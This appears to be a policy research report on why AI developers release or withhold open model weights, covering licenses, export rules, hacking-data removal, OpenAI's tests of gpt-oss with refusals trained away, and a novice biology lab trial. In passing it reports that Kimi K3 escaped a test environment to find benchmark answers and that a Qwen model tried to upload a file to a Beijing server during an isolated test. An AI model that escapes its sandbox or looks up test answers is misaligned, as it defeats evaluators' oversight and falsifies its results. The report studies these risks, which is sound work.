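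Qwen defined both kinds of business in the license for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. A company offers "Model as a Service" if it gives outsiders access to a model with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". An "AI Work Assistant" is a separate product designed mainly for coding or office work with AI. The license's examples are Qoder and QwenWork, which Alibaba sells. Translation tools and shopping assistants don't count, and a company can use the model internally without asking permission.

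If the Max license defines these terms in the same way, it protects Alibaba's API against other hosts and its coding and office products against imitations built on its own model, but it doesn't protect Alibaba from competition in general. A bank, a hospital or a game studio can build Qwen3.8-Max into its products and has no obligation to Alibaba unless it's very large, in which case it must display a name. Small hosts can also compete with Alibaba, which Mistral's license for Large 4 doesn't allow. They have less freedom with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, because that license has no $50 million floor.

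Like the revenue clause in Muse Spark Open's license, these conditions do not address misuse. The Flash-Next license does require users to obey the law, but they already had to.

The license also makes it cheaper for Alibaba to open a flagship. Before the release, Forkast reported that Alibaba planned to take a share of the revenue from open weights. In the worked example, 2,000 customers left for other hosts or their own machines. If all of them went to large hosts that paid Alibaba $400 a month for each, Alibaba would earn some income from customers it had lost, and the number of new customers needed would fall modestly, from about 5,050 to about 4,340. Investors seemed pleased with the release. Forkast reported a 7% rise in Alibaba's Hong Kong shares, though some of that may have been due to the model's quality.

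### Could risk explain the changes?

Alibaba kept Qwen3.7-Max closed in May, but less than three months later it published the weights of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-Max. This counts against the explanation that it withheld Qwen3.7-Max because it thought the weights were too dangerous to publish. By Qwen's own figures, Qwen3.8-Max beat Qwen3.7-Max on all 31 benchmarks. On DeepSWE 1.1, a test of software engineering, it scored 56.6, while Qwen3.7-Max scored 21.6. These benchmarks don't measure danger directly, but a model that is so much better at programming is unlikely to be worse at writing malicious code.

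Alibaba may have improved the stronger model's safeguards, though it doesn't appear to have said so. A better safety explanation is that Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open model of similar strength, had already lowered the marginal risk of releasing it. The August release is therefore equally consistent with caution and with trying not to lose developers to Moonshot.

The same argument doesn't work for November. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the 4th, twelve days before Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max. Alibaba said Qwen4-Max beat that model on some coding tests, but according to Stan, it scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding test, to Kimi K3.1's 67.2. By Park's count, Qwen4-Max came first on only four of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba published. If a strong open rival made it safe to publish a flagship in August, a stronger rival should have made it safe in November. Qwen4-Max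 could still be unusually dangerous in some area that these benchmarks don't measure, such as biology.

Alibaba told Reuters that its own tests of Qwen4-Max showed no sign that the model would make people much more capable of doing dangerous things, according to Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026). This is the most useful evidence in the Alibaba case, because a developer that withholds models only for safety should be willing to publish one that it has tested and found safe.

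The tests, however, may have covered only the model as Alibaba serves it, with its refusals in place. People who download the weights can train the refusals away, so a model can pass such a test and still be too dangerous to publish. Alibaba doesn't appear to have said which version it tested. It kept the model closed, but it had also taken a precaution that would have given some protection in an open release. During training, it removed data aimed at improving the model's attack skills and kept data on finding and fixing flaws. Removing refusals can't restore a skill the model never learned, though an attacker with enough data could try to teach it.

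Competition also doesn't fully explain why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed in November. If Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max to keep up with an open Kimi model, it had the same reason to open Qwen4-Max, which wasn't clearly better than the free alternatives, so something else must have changed.

Alibaba may have withheld Qwen4-Max to protect its design. It had built Qwen3.8-Max on the architecture of Qwen3.5, which was already public, so releasing the weights revealed few new ideas. For Qwen4-Max it redesigned three parts of the model, and on its internal test of office tasks the average cost per task fell from $4.43 to $1.67. Anyone who got the weights could study how Alibaba had done this, and rival hosts could offer the cheaper model too. Park notes that Alibaba described the changes but didn't publish the detailed equations. Protecting the design would explain fairly well why Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max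 and kept Qwen4-Max closed, but the secrecy may not last. If the smaller Qwen4 models share the new design, Alibaba will reveal much of it when it opens them.

As with Mistral, commercial motives alone are probably enough to explain why Alibaba kept some models closed before August. It had income to protect, and neither its conduct nor its statements suggest that concern about danger affected the decision. Commercial motives are probably enough to explain Qwen4-Max too, but a safety motive is somewhat more plausible there because Alibaba had visibly started attending to misuse.

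### Unpublished safety work and official pressure

Alibaba's lack of a published threshold is weak evidence that it had no internal one, because Chinese developers in general disclose very little about their safety work. The consultancy SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine Chinese developers up to September 2026 and found published safety results for only 31, or 3.6%, Radar Digital reports. The developers may have run many more tests than they published.

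If secret safety work explains Alibaba's decisions, its staff would have had to find Qwen3.7-Max too dangerous to publish, Qwen3.8-Max acceptable and Qwen4-Max too dangerous again, and then tell Reuters that they had found no significant danger in Qwen4-Max. That is possible, since different models can have different dangerous skills, but believing it requires a good deal of trust. Alibaba could make the explanation more credible by publishing its test results for all three models.

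Alibaba may also have worried that releasing more weights would hurt its reputation. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said that the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. But outsiders caught the problem because they could run the model under their own controls. A closed model would probably not reassure a customer worried about files reaching China, since every request would go to Alibaba.

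Finally, Chinese officials may have asked Alibaba to keep its best model in China. Forkast reported in August that the commerce ministry had signalled possible export rules on AI. The draft that followed in October would make licensing simpler for open-source releases, which gives Alibaba little reason to avoid them, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro after that draft came out. No public evidence rules out that officials privately gave Alibaba advice they didn't give Moonshot, a smaller company. Their motive might have been national security, industrial policy or fear of misuse, and such advice would make Alibaba's decision a safety decision only if the officials were worried about safety.

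## Moonshot and Zhipu: open flagships with commercial conditions

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days before Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without them. Moonshot is the smaller company, with no large cloud business to fall back on, yet it found a way to charge for an open flagship and tried to make the model less dangerous before releasing it. (Alibaba has a stake in that approach too, since *Kimi Kimi on the Wall* names it as a main investor in Moonshot.)

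According to the blog Interconnected, Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that those models were good and cheap. So Moonshot's openness had a commercial purpose from the start, and a company that opens its models to get noticed may have less reason to do so once it is famous.

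Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on 16 July 2026 for $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and promised to release the weights by 27 July (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that within days Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. A developer short of capacity loses less business when other companies host its model, because they can serve customers it has no machines for. They can also serve customers who would never send their data to a Chinese company.

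### The Kimi K3 license

Moonshot's license for Kimi K2, from July 2025, added one condition to a standard permissive license. As Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recounts, very large commercial users had to display the model's name. The license for K3 keeps that condition and adds a revenue clause for hosting companies. These are the terms in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*:

| Who is using K3 | What the license requires |
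|---|---|
| A company using it only internally | Neither an agreement nor the name |
| A company that sells access to language models, if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months | A separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use |
| A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | "Kimi K3" displayed prominently |
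| Anyone using it through Moonshot's products or a certified partner | Neither an agreement nor the name |

The $20 million in the second row includes all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, not just their income from hosting. If a company with that much revenue sells access to any language model, not just Kimi, it needs Moonshot's agreement even to build K3 into an unrelated commercial product. But the license exempts services that only pass requests to another host, and products that use the model only within specific features.

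Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. Alibaba later set its own threshold at $50 million for Qwen3.8-Max. The K3 license requires users to obey the law but has no other rule against dangerous uses.

The blog thinks it a good bet that the agreements will give Moonshot a share of the hosts' revenue. An example with invented costs shows why that would be attractive. Suppose a host spends $9 to produce a million output tokens. If it owes Moonshot nothing, it can undercut Moonshot's $15 price and make money at anything above $9. If it must hand over 20% of its revenue, it breaks even only at:

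p = c / (1 − s) = $9 / 0.8 = $11.25

Here p is the price, c is the host's cost and s is Moonshot's share. The agreement therefore limits how far hosts can undercut Moonshot. A host charging $15 per million tokens would pay Moonshot $3. Moonshot would make $6 by serving the customer itself at the same cost, but only if it had a machine free, so a revenue share is worth most to a developer that is short of computing power.

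A hosting agreement can also restrict customers in ways that the public license doesn't. Databricks forbids its customers to use Kimi models or their output to build competing AI systems. The K3 license doesn't prohibit this for people who download the weights.

The revenue clause also exposes Moonshot to legal risk in the United States, where officials have been debating how to discourage the use of Chinese open models. Before K3, an American host could download Kimi weights without dealing with Moonshot. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official whom Interconnected cites, argued that courts might not let the government prohibit this, since a download could count as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with Moonshot is much easier to prohibit, because the Commerce Department can block transactions with companies from countries it calls foreign adversaries, and sanctions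 would rule out doing business with Moonshot.

This was a real danger for Moonshot, because the White House accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Moonshot added the clause anyway, which suggests it badly wanted the income or thought a ban unlikely.

Moonshot may also want to show investors that open models can earn money. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open AI model*, Moonshot is preparing for a Hong Kong listing by unwinding its VIE structure, which gives foreign investors contracts with a Chinese business instead of direct ownership. Companies seeking to list there have to describe their main business risks. If Moonshot disclosed in its prospectus that it loses API customers because its weights are free, that would be better evidence of commercial pressure than anything in a launch post, although lawyers also list risks that nobody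 expects to materialise.

### Zhipu sells first and publishes later

Zhipu already has public shareholders, and they don't seem to mind open releases. *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped in June 2026 after it released the model. Zhipu was also selling a subscription at a tenth of the price of Anthropic's premium plans. Chang saw the release as part of an effort by Chinese developers to win users facing price rises from American companies. A share price can rise for many reasons, but the jump is some evidence against the theory that investors always push developers to close their best models.

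Zhipu first offered GLM-5.3 through paid access. In mid-August the model was available through the GLM Coding Plan, Zhipu's subscription for programmers, and the company said it would publish the weights soon, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). Lambert dates the open model's release to 18 August, days later.

Zhipu could plausibly have withheld GLM-5.3 for safety reasons. It reported that the model had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including one in code written four decades ago. On CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, though it trailed on other security tests. Zhipu advertised these skills and promised to release the model's weights in the same launch.

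Later that month, Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash when it confirmed that this was Ox Alpha, the model it had been testing anonymously, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026).

TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported that GLM-5.4, which can read images, went on sale through the Coding Plan in November. GLM-5.3 was also a subscription product at first, so this doesn't show that Zhipu has changed its policy. But if Zhipu kept GLM-5.4's weights private for months, the obvious explanation would be customers' shift to cloud APIs, which Zhang Peng described to investors.

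### Why wait to publish the weights?

Moonshot has twice sold a flagship for a week and a half before publishing it.

| Model | First sold | Weights published | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July | 11 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November | 12 days |

The commercial reading is that the developer gets a short period of exclusive sales while public interest is highest. The safety reading is that it gets time to test the model and watch how people use it while it can still change its mind. Moonshot gave a third reason when it launched K3, saying it was working with hosts and open-source maintainers to ensure a reliable rollout.

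That third reason is credible for K3, because the model had an unusual design and existing hosting software couldn't run it without a lot of work. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes building support for it with Moonshot and Nvidia in time for the release. The capacity shortage also makes exclusive sales a weaker explanation, because Moonshot couldn't take on new subscribers for at least part of the period. But Moonshot could have used the time to sign agreements with hosts.

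The wait for K3.1 Pro is harder to explain this way. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training, so hosts should have had far less to prepare. If technical work had determined the length of the wait, it should have been shorter than K3's, but it was a day longer. Moonshot may have repeated a schedule that had worked, and the extra days of exclusive sales did it no harm.

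The evidence for the safety reading is weak. Moonshot announced both release dates at launch, and the download page for K3 had a countdown clock, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026) shows. A company can stop a countdown, but Moonshot doesn't appear to have named any test result that would make it do so.

Outsiders tested K3 during the wait. On 23 July, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, published a joint assessment with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for such work in June, scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious attack, running any code on the target, while the best closed models did so in about half of the 41 tasks. K3 completed a simulated attack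 on a small corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one attempt out of ten.

CAISI also found that K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting any of this. Moonshot published the weights four days later, on schedule. Moonshot may have found the results reassuring, since K3 was well behind the best closed models. But K3 was better at hacking than any model the public could already download. The British institute had planned to run its standard tests only after the weights were public, so either the wait was too short for the full set of government tests, or Moonshot hadn't arranged it with those tests in mind.

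*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, says a developer delaying a release for safety should widen access in stages, each coming "only when the evidence supports it". Under such a policy, some releases would arrive late and others might never happen, but Moonshot's two releases arrived when promised.

The best way to separate the explanations would be to see what changes the release date. Postponing a release after a bad test result, even though Moonshot's hosts were ready and a rival was about to publish, would be strong evidence of a safety motive. If Moonshot instead waited until a large cloud company had signed a revenue-sharing agreement, that would suggest a commercial one. It would also help to know whether testers get a version without refusals during the wait, as Mistral promised for Large 4, and whether Moonshot makes customers wait as long for small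 models that earn little and pose little danger.

### Removing the hacking data from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot made a more serious attempt at safety before it launched K3.1 Pro. It noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising as training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

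Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, a compiled copy of the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program and run code of its choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other models.

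| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal worked, but not very well. The extra training would have raised the score 57.2 percentage points above K3's, and the released model kept 47.7 of those points, about five-sixths of the gain. The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

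Even that difference could shrink if an attacker made more attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, six attempts instead of three would raise the two scores to about 96% and 99%. This calculation overstates the effect, because real tasks vary in difficulty and the released model would probably fail some of them however often it tried. Still, an attacker with the weights can make as many attempts as they can afford, and the developer can't stop them by closing an account.

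The removal was probably limited because exploiting a flaw takes many of the same skills as fixing one. A model that can read a large program, work out why it crashes and keep trying until something works already has most of the skills it needs to exploit a flaw. Moonshot could have removed more of the programming data, but customers pay for programming ability. K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the coding test Moonshot used to advertise the model.

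Like Alibaba's precaution with Qwen4-Max, the removal is harder to undo than trained refusals. It's also mildly costly to Moonshot, because security teams will pay for a model that is good at exploiting flaws, as Mistral's marketing of Large 4 shows, and Moonshot gave up some of that skill. The removal is better evidence of concern about misuse than anything in the license.

Moonshot also stated a rule that its open models should not push "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open weights help organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

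The problem with this rule is that it compares open models with closed ones, which have refusals and account monitoring that an attacker can't simply remove. An open model can therefore add a lot of marginal risk even if a closed one is more capable. Thinking Machines makes a similar point about its own models, warning that it is important but not sufficient to find that a release doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities.

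The comparison with DeepSeek is a better defence. Attackers could already download V4.1-Flash, which beat the released K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than V4.1-Flash. So the 9.5-point cut, though small, may have kept the release from raising the level of hacking skill available to everyone. But this is only one test, and an attacker might find K3.1 Pro more useful for other parts of an attack.

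Moonshot could follow its rule and still publish everything because it was behind the leading developers. Under the same rule, a leading developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic would have to keep its best model closed until others caught up, or remove far more skill from it than Moonshot did. Moonshot's example is therefore a stronger argument against withholding mid-field models such as Qwen4-Max than against withholding the most capable ones.

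Moonshot may soon have to apply the rule to itself. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that, at launch, K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index. If a later Kimi model were also the best at hacking, Moonshot would have to withhold very valuable weights or abandon its rule. Withholding them would also help API sales, so outsiders would again struggle to tell whether the motive was safety or sales.

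### China's draft export controls

A week before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. The draft cited the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems.

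The proposal is unlikely to have prompted Moonshot to remove the hacking data, because a week is very little time to filter the data, retrain a model of almost 3 trillion parameters and test it against an unfiltered version. Moonshot may have expected the proposal, though, since the ministry had signalled possible rules in August. It also had other reasons to act by then. CAISI had published its findings in July, and in August K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

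According to AsiaOne's earlier report, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' access to a model through a website, app or API. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt.

For a developer with a model on the restricted list, selling API access from China would thus involve the least paperwork. Publishing the weights would require a simplified license, and installing a private copy on a foreign host's servers would presumably require a full one. This gives a Chinese developer a slight reason to prefer a closed model, but it makes an open release easier than a private deal with a foreign cloud company. Once the weights are public, the exemption should let Moonshot's foreign hosts keep running them.

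Officials may have more influence than the draft suggests. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If that requirement covers open releases, officials had a chance to object to K3.1 Pro. Moonshot still published the weights on the promised date.

Some officials like open releases. The Beijing government celebrated K3 as a local achievement in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. A city's publicity office doesn't decide export policy, but a company praised this way may find it awkward to stop releasing its models openly.

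The final rules could still lead a Chinese developer to keep its weights in China. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the developer was responding to the rules or protecting its revenue, because it could keep selling API access to foreigners in either case.

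## How much risk open weights add: OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Moonshot's rule that its open models shouldn't advance the frontier of hacking ability is only useful if someone can measure how much danger publishing a model's weights would add. In 2025, before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to measure this by training private copies to be as dangerous as it could make them and then testing them.

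### Why open weights are riskier than an API

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer withdraw it, monitor its users or fix every copy, and other people can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. An open-weight model is therefore as dangerous as the worst version anyone can make from it, now or years later, whereas the danger of a closed model is roughly that of the version its developer runs.

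For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of skill than a closed one. Staff at Zhipu, also called Z.AI, wrote it with staff at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. Zhipu publishes the weights of its flagship models, so it had little commercial reason to endorse a stricter standard for open models.

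Most people couldn't alter a large model, but this gives limited protection because one capable group can do it and publish the result for everyone else to download. Size still helps somewhat, because running and retraining the largest open models takes so much hardware and expertise. Tse and colleagues therefore think the misuse risk from these models comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

A developer that can't see how people use its model also learns less from its mistakes. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 partly because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But when copies run on private machines, a lack of reports may only mean that nobody can see whether people are misusing the model.

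Tse and colleagues warn that a business can accidentally weaken a model's refusals just by training it further on ordinary data. Bengio and colleagues say attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which would be harder to probe directly because of monitoring.

The safety argument for withholding weights is strongest when the possible harm is very large and better tests are a few months away, because a developer that waits can still release the weights later.

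Waiting to release weights also delays their benefits. Security teams can run open models on their own systems, and researchers can examine them in ways an API doesn't allow. Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous. The case for waiting is also mostly about misuse and accidents. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes people more likely to lose control of AI.

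### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI released two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. The larger has 117 billion parameters and can run on a single data-centre chip. Other developers had mostly estimated the danger of open models by checking how often the released version refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a determined attacker would alter the model before making such requests.

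The OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker who had skilled engineers and could spend millions of dollars on computing power, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they made a version of the larger model that almost never refused. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. OpenAI kept all of these versions private.

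OpenAI's risk framework sets a threshold called "High". In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices enough help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High in biology and cybersecurity, so o3 served as the baseline. The table combines the study's comparisons with the expert scores in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

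| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Below the median expert (42%) |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | Lower | Clearly higher | Below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) |
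| Long written questions on biological threats | Lower | About equal | Above the expert baseline (20%) |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Three points lower | Not compared | No human baseline |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared | No human baseline |

The small lead over o3 in the first row depends on which version OpenAI tested. In the model card, which uses the version OpenAI released, o3 comes first.

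SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1.

Training gpt-oss for hacking made little difference. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional hacking puzzles. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't. Many of the failures came from poor time management, misused tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, which have little to do with hacking. Developers are trying to remove these weaknesses from all their models, so the weaknesses are a poor long-term safeguard.

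The study also has a discouraging result for developers who hope to make open models safer by filtering their training data. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability and no such reduction. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful examples before training made models ten times more resistant to later tampering than defences added afterwards did. The two findings are compatible, because a model can still learn plenty from half the data. Moonshot's partial success with hacking data also suggests that the benefits of filtering are limited.

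### The outside review and the decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss hadn't reached High capability in biology or cybersecurity, even after the extra training. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

Three outside reviewers had commented on the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. It added a test of lab procedures and more training data on finding errors in such procedures.

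The review was genuine but narrow. METR (2025) says that OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and that METR didn't judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI approve METR's account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft, though it says its conclusions stayed the same.

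METR's main remaining complaint was about the threshold for High. It had urged OpenAI to publish clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. OpenAI later said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't tell METR what they were. So outsiders don't know what score would have made gpt-oss fail.

The missing criteria matter because o3, the yardstick, was itself close to the line. By METR's count, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was the test on published lab procedures. One recommendation was to drop that test because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it. (On the new test of unpublished procedures, o3 was also below the expert level.)

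In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, which can browse and act on the web, as High in biology, so concern about risk could explain why it kept that model's weights private. Risk explains o3 less well, since OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High and was willing to publish a model that scored only slightly worse. A modified o3 might have reached High, and OpenAI could reasonably have wanted a safety margin. But OpenAI also sold o3 as a product, so the commercial reason would probably have been enough to keep its weights private.

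### Working out the marginal risk

Marginal risk can be written as a difference:

marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes the weights − risk if it doesn't

Some risk exists without the open weights, because attackers already have search engines, textbooks and other AI models. Marginal risk can even be negative if publishing the weights helps defenders more than attackers.

OpenAI couldn't measure harm directly, so it compared test scores. At first it mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, the strongest open model when SecureBio began its work. The altered gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher on SecureBio's tests, a rough measure of how much it would have added to what people could already download. Partway through the process, Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking. Both were competitive with the altered gpt-oss on biology, which lowered the estimated marginal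 risk, and OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss wouldn't significantly advance what open models could do.

OpenAI didn't give the rival models the same malicious training, so it probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss would add. But a few points on a test could matter a great deal if they cover the step where attackers usually fail. OpenAI also didn't compare gpt-oss with other open models on hacking, so its conclusion about the open frontier covers only biology.

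The estimate of added risk also depends on what attackers can get from closed models. For biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, which it used as an upper limit on what someone could extract from the closed model by tricking it. Gpt-oss added almost no risk in that comparison. But OpenAI's customers don't get that version of o3, and OpenAI can close their accounts, so the comparison makes open weights look safer than they are. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists how much risk open models add over closed ones as an unresolved question.

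### How small steps add up

If each developer compares its model only with the last one released, every release can look harmless while the total risk keeps rising. Suppose every new open model scores 4 points above the best existing one on a test of dangerous skills. A rule that allows any release within 5 points of the best open model would allow them all, and after ten releases the score would be 40 points higher. A fixed ceiling 25 points above the starting level would allow six releases and stop the seventh.

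Wallace and colleagues make the same objection to relying on their own comparison, warning that a series of releases could push open models to High or beyond without any single large jump. Bengio and colleagues also note that seemingly acceptable increases can compound.

A fixed ceiling has its own problem. Once a rival has published an equally dangerous model, withholding another one costs the developer money and may protect nobody. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, because no common standard exists. Marginal risk is the right measure for one company deciding about one model. It can't tell governments, or developers acting together, when open models in general have become too dangerous. A company that cites it should therefore also say what total level of danger it would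 refuse to add to. (Meta's thresholds raise the same issue.)

### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

OpenAI's biology tests measured whether models could answer questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who could each attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers ran the models without the usual safety classifiers, which makes the trial more relevant to open weights.

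The participants worked alone on tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy research. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the study's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

The models may still have helped a little. In the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that the AI group was 1.32 times as likely as the internet group to complete the core sequence, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI raises a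 novice's chance from 6.6% to about 15.5%, the top of that range.

The study had so little statistical power because the work was much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant gain does not show that there was no gain.

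The trial is still good evidence that test scores overstate how much mid-2025 models helped beginners. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, possibly because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading instructions. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. These results make the release of gpt-oss look safer in hindsight, since it scored no better overall than the closed models in the trial and couldn't process images. But the trial didn't involve trained biologists, who are better able to spot a model's mistakes. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, which would be obstacles for a real attacker.

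### How far open models lag behind

A leading developer that withholds its weights can delay the spread of a dangerous skill for roughly as long as open models trail closed ones. After that, another developer will probably publish a model with the same skill, unless other developers withhold their weights too.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on what researchers measure. Epoch AI, a research group, averages many tests into one index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks only at hacking and related skills. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores.

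| Source | Measure | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests may better show how a model would perform on an unfamiliar task. The lag on dangerous skills could therefore be longer than the general lag, as Barry's figure also suggests.

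A six-month delay helps more against some dangers than others. In cybersecurity, defenders can use a closed model during that time to find and repair flaws before attackers get an equally good open one. Attackers move quickly once they have the open model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. In biology, six months is very little time to develop vaccines or improve the screening of DNA orders.

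### Why the 2025 results don't settle the question for late 2026

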